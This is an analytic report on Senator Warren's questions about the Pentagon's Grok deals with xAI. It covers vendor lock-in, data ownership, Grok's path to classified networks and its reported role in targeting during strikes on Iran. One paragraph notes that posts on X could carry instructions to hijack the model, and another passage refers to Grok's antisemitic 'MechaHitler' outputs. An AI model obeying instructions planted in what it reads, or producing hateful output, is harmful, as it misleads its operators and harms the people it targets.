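Warren was worried about dependence on one AI supplier before xAI won a Pentagon contract. On 28 May 2025, a week after Musk met Hegseth, she sent Hegseth a letter about competition in AI buying, which Taylor and Ulmer covered in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*. She asked how the Pentagon would avoid "lock-in", where a customer finds it too costly to leave a supplier, and how it would stop companies from illegally training commercial AI on government data. She asked for answers by 9 June.

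That letter did not mention Grok or its competitors, as Taylor and Ulmer noted, and Warren reused its main sentence on competition almost word for word in September. She and Eric Schmitt, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, had also recently reintroduced a bill with measures to encourage competition in the Pentagon's AI purchases. Her concern about lock-in was therefore more than a pretext for attacking Musk, and at least one Republican shared it.

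Suppose an army depot uses Grok to draft orders for spare parts. For two years, its staff correct the drafts, and xAI uses those corrections to improve the system. The depot then looks for a cheaper supplier. If only xAI has the corrections, a rival has to start from the raw maintenance records, and the depot faces another two years of poor drafts. xAI can therefore raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost the depot. If the depot owns the corrections and can give them to the rival, xAI has much less power over it.

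The Pentagon would need two separate protections. A limit on what xAI may do with the data would protect secrets and service members' privacy, and a right to take the data elsewhere in a usable form would keep the price down. Warren's office treated them as one when it said that without limits on Musk's use of data, the government could find it difficult to switch. The two are connected, because a company that can learn from the government's data gains an advantage over companies that can't, but a ban on training would not by itself give the depot its corrections back.

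Having four suppliers makes lock-in less likely across the Pentagon, but it protects the depot less, because the depot would probably build its work around one of them. The company already in place has another advantage because it might get a production deal without competing bids.

Warren's office said there were "no indications" that the agreement limits what xAI may do with Pentagon data. This is a weaker point than her office suggested, because the Pentagon has not published the agreement. DefenseScoop reported Warren's fear that Musk could use the deal to harvest service members' personal data for training, but the agreement may forbid this. The terms xAI publishes for other customers do not govern this deal.

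Outsiders also cannot assume that the usual protections apply. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to prohibit suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, but it exempted national security systems. Any such limit on xAI would therefore have to come from terms the CDAO negotiated.

Six months after her September letter, Warren wrote in *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that it was "unclear" what assurances xAI had given about its handling of data. She also asked for the Pentagon's emails and text messages with Musk and its notes from meetings with him. Such records could show whether he had sought special treatment, but her request covered only the newer deal on classified systems, so it would not include records from his time in government.

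## How has the Pentagon responded?

The Pentagon has not publicly explained why it chose xAI or publicly answered Warren's questions. In the year after her letter, it nonetheless agreed to put Grok on classified networks, used the chatbot in a targeting system during the war with Iran, and made it available to the Pentagon's whole workforce.

### What did it say about the award?

The Pentagon gave its fullest public defence before Warren sent her letter. Ten days after the "MechaHitler" posts, it said in a statement to NBC News for *Musk's xAI was a late addition* that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs", but that these risks "did not warrant excluding" the models from prototyping. It said officials would manage the risks during the work.

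That is a reasonable case for a $2 million trial, because officials can drop a prototype that fails. The case is weaker for using Grok in live operations, where a wrong answer can do harm before anyone notices. The Pentagon also treated Grok's outputs as typical of frontier AI. Warren later disputed this, calling the deal "uniquely troubling". The CDAO did not answer written questions from NBC News about why it had chosen xAI.

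In a second statement a few days later, the Pentagon said each company would first spend several weeks with officials, discussing defence problems and deciding what to build. So the agreement had a scope of work, but xAI's projects were probably still undecided in July. By Warren's deadline in late September, officials should have been able to describe them.

The Pentagon also cited the requirement for network authorisation. Parham said this step had taken OpenAI and Anthropic more than a year, and that xAI was far behind them.

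When DefenseScoop asked about Warren's concerns and whether Hegseth would reply, a spokesperson wrote, "For Congressional correspondence, the department responds directly to the author." Neither Warren nor the Pentagon appears to have published a reply, though Hegseth may have sent one privately.

### How Grok's role grew

| Date | Decision | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | The GSA offers Grok to federal agencies | Not a Pentagon decision |
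| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon agrees to add Grok to GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified (Impact Level 5) |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon and xAI sign a further agreement | Classified |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies | Classified (Impact Levels 6 and 7) |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok opens on GenAI.mil | Sensitive unclassified (Impact Level 5) |

The September deal came a day after Warren's deadline, but it was not a reply to her, since the General Services Administration made it, not the Pentagon. It offered agencies Grok 4 and a faster version for 18 months, with xAI engineers to help install them. The deal has some bearing on the Pentagon because agencies could upgrade to subscriptions that meet military security levels. Musk praised Trump in the announcement, so their summer feud had evidently cooled.

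GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. Later that month, the Department of War promised Grok to all three million military and civilian staff, starting in early 2026, in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. xAI said in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) that the Pentagon had selected it for "Mission Systems" as well as office work.

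Officials also promised users live information from X. This weakens one of the better replies to Warren, that a military Grok would not see the kind of posts from strangers that had triggered the public version's misbehavior. Anyone could also post instructions on X to hijack the model, and xAI had admitted that earlier models were vulnerable to this. The Pentagon did not say how it would screen the posts. It may have dropped the plan to use X, since it did not mention X in its announcement when Grok finally opened on the portal.

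In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, Hegseth thanked Musk and said Grok would "go live later this month" on GenAI.mil, according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also set up a team that could waive any requirement not fixed by law, and listed testing, contracting and authority to operate among the "barriers" he was "blowing up". Six months earlier, the Pentagon had offered the authorisation step as an assurance about xAI.

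There is no public evidence that his team waived anything for Grok. The portal launch came seven months later than he had promised, which would be odd if officials had skipped the checks. The Pentagon has not explained the delay. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on the same day as Grok, so the cause may not have been specific to xAI.

Grok's move towards classified work was quicker. A defence official confirmed the February agreement to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI had accepted "all lawful use" as the standard, meaning that it would impose no limits beyond those in law. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, and the Pentagon was preparing to drop it because Anthropic would not accept that standard. Officials therefore had a practical reason to sign xAI, regardless of any wish to favour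 Musk, though that reason is not evidence of whether Grok was safe enough for the work.

Axios also reported that Grok was already available in the military's unclassified systems, so some staff could presumably use it there before it reached the main portal.

The Pentagon announced the agreements in May with SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, and with OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In the same release, the Pentagon said it was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", the problem Warren had raised twice in 2025. But it published no terms on who owns the data and corrections that build up as staff use a model.

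When Grok became available on GenAI.mil at the end of August, the Department of War called it "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", using SpaceX's name for its line of government services. The department gave mundane examples of how staff could use it: market research for people who buy equipment, and supply chain work for logistics staff. It also said GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.7 million users, but that total covered nine months of use, nearly all of it before Grok arrived.

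Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Claude was missing from the portal because of the same dispute over contractual limits. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

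### Did Grok help strike 2,000 targets in Iran?

The Pentagon made its most specific statement about Grok in a lawsuit over air pollution. In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and an affiliate over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power the data centres behind Grok, and the NAACP says the companies run them without the required permit. On 15 June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, by then the head of the CDAO.

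According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), Stanley wrote that Grok was deployed in Maven Smart Systems to support missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Maven combines data from many sources for use in a conflict, and the military uses it to help select targets. Stanley gave the example of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, in which US forces sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes.

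News outlets disagreed about whether Stanley had credited Grok or Maven with enabling the strikes on Iran. Fields (2026) reported in The Hill's *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* that the chatbot had "enabled" them. AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, published by Space War, reported that Maven had enabled them, with Grok as one part of Maven. AFP's version is more cautious and fits better with what Maven is. But Stanley went on to praise the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", so he clearly meant to give Grok some of the credit.

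But he did not explain how operators used Grok, as Terrill pointed out. His list of Grok's functions also included writing reports, managing personnel and planning medical supplies. Supporting the strikes could mean summarising intelligence for an analyst or proposing what to bomb, which are very different roles.

The dates are another reason for caution. According to Axios, Claude was still the only model on the systems used for battlefield operations on 23 February. The war was under way by 12 March, the date of an analysis of the military's use of AI in the war, which Warren later cited. Grok could therefore have been on those systems for at most a few weeks before the first four days of strikes, and perhaps for much less. Maven originally ran on Claude, and Claude may have done much of the work Stanley described.

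He was also writing to help a supplier. He argued that if the NAACP shut down the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train new models and the Pentagon's ability to carry out its mission "will be impaired". Because he was under oath, his statement is strong evidence that Grok was in Maven and supported targeting. It is weaker evidence of how much Grok mattered, because making Grok sound indispensable helped the government's case.

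xAI made a similar claim in October, in a brief to a federal appeals court. It said that US forces rely on Grok "for targeting operations" in a current conflict, which it did not name, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). For support, xAI cited sworn statements from the lower court, so the brief adds little independent evidence.

Stanley's account bears on two of Warren's original complaints. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, he described the Grok Gov Model as one of the "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. A derivative can have better or worse safeguards than the original, but its origin makes the commercial models' test results relevant to the Pentagon.

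The other complaint was about dependence on one supplier. In May and August, the Pentagon said its range of suppliers prevented lock-in. In June, it told a court a setback to one of them would harm national security. Warren was right to worry if Grok had become that hard to replace within a few months, but Stanley overstated the danger if the Pentagon could easily switch to another model.

### Warren's letters in 2026

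Warren wrote to Hegseth about Grok again on 15 March 2026, three weeks after the classified deal became public, and set a deadline of 30 March. (NBC News' *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks* gave the deadline as 27 March.) On 6 July she sent another letter, about all eight companies in the May announcement, with a deadline of 20 July. She asked several of her 2025 questions again in a new form and dropped one.

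| Question in September 2025 | Letter of March 2026 | Letter of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials discuss the award with Musk while he was in government? | Requests communications with Musk, but only about the classified deal | Not raised |
| Was there a "DOGE review"? | Not raised | Not raised |
| What is xAI's scope of work? | Requests a copy of the classified deal | Requests the full terms of all eight agreements |
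| How will the Pentagon use Grok in operations? | Asks about classified and critical operational systems | Asks whether AI helps select targets |
| Who is accountable for failures? | Asks about safeguards against leaks, attacks and targeting errors | Asks about human oversight and checks on targeting data |
| How does xAI's agreement differ from the others? | Not raised | Asks whether all eight have the same terms |

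The March letter, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published in full, was more demanding about Grok itself. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process, and whether it had made xAI address concerns from the NSA, the GSA and the Pentagon's own former chief of responsible AI. These questions were better than some of those in 2025 because they concerned particular documents that officials either had or did not have.

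By July, Warren no longer treated xAI as a special case. Only one question in Warren (2026) singled out the company, and it was about how the terms of its February deal differed from those announced in May. She also asked how the Pentagon chose its suppliers, what tests it used to compare their models, and what limits it had accepted on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This partly answers the objection that her first letter ignored the risks of the other companies' models.

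Neither letter settles whether Hegseth answered the first one. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the press release for the March letter, mentions the September complaint but no response. In July, Warren accused the Pentagon of a "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers", but the earlier request she cited was a letter of 23 March 2026 about Anthropic. If Hegseth had given her a detailed reply in 2025, she would probably have quoted or disputed it in March, though a brief private acknowledgement is possible.

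Warren also asked in July whether the Pentagon used AI "as part of target selection at any stage". Three weeks earlier, Stanley had told the court in Mississippi that Grok supported targeting. The Pentagon had therefore already put part of the answer on the public record, to protect xAI's power supply.

### Other inquiries in Congress

Other members of Congress had questioned the award before Warren did. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called it "wrong" and "dangerous" in a floor speech the day after the announcement. On 18 July 2025, ten House members asked Hegseth whether Musk could personally alter the answers of Grok for Government, and whether the Pentagon had audited the model since the antisemitic posts. The first question was pertinent because xAI had often blamed Grok's failures on changes to its instructions.

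Six senators wrote in February 2026, after Hegseth's speech at SpaceX, and asked for answers by 2 March. They asked whether officials had reviewed Grok's past failures or compared it with other models before the announcement, and whether X or SpaceX would be able to see what military staff typed into Grok (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). SpaceX could gain from seeing how the Pentagon plans and buys. None of these members appears to have published an answer from the Pentagon.

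The House Armed Services Committee was in a stronger position because it writes the annual defence bill. In July 2025 it adopted a proposal by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, about how the CDAO had made the awards. According to the committee's *CHM EN BLOC 4*, a list of amendments, she wanted the contracting strategy, evaluation factors, scoring metrics and details of any bid protests. Those records would reveal much about how xAI was selected. The committee directed Hegseth to provide a briefing by 1 January 2026, according to Mintz's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees’ Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*.

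Trump signed the final defence act on 18 December 2025, according to Briefing Papers' *FY 2026 NDAA*, but it is unclear whether the act included the request. Committees often put such instructions in the report that accompanies a bill, and the Pentagon normally follows them, though they are not legally binding. There is no public sign that this briefing took place, but officials often brief committees in private.

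In the latest inquiry, sent to the White House on 28 October 2026, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked Trump about reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, which US forces did a few weeks later. The two members also requested a closed-door briefing that would cover contracts with AI companies (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

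House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote of a military error of the kind Warren had feared. US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report alleged that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then found that the report's author had relied on an AI chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The Democrats did not name the chatbot.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an audit, an inspector general's report or a congressional hearing devoted to the xAI award.
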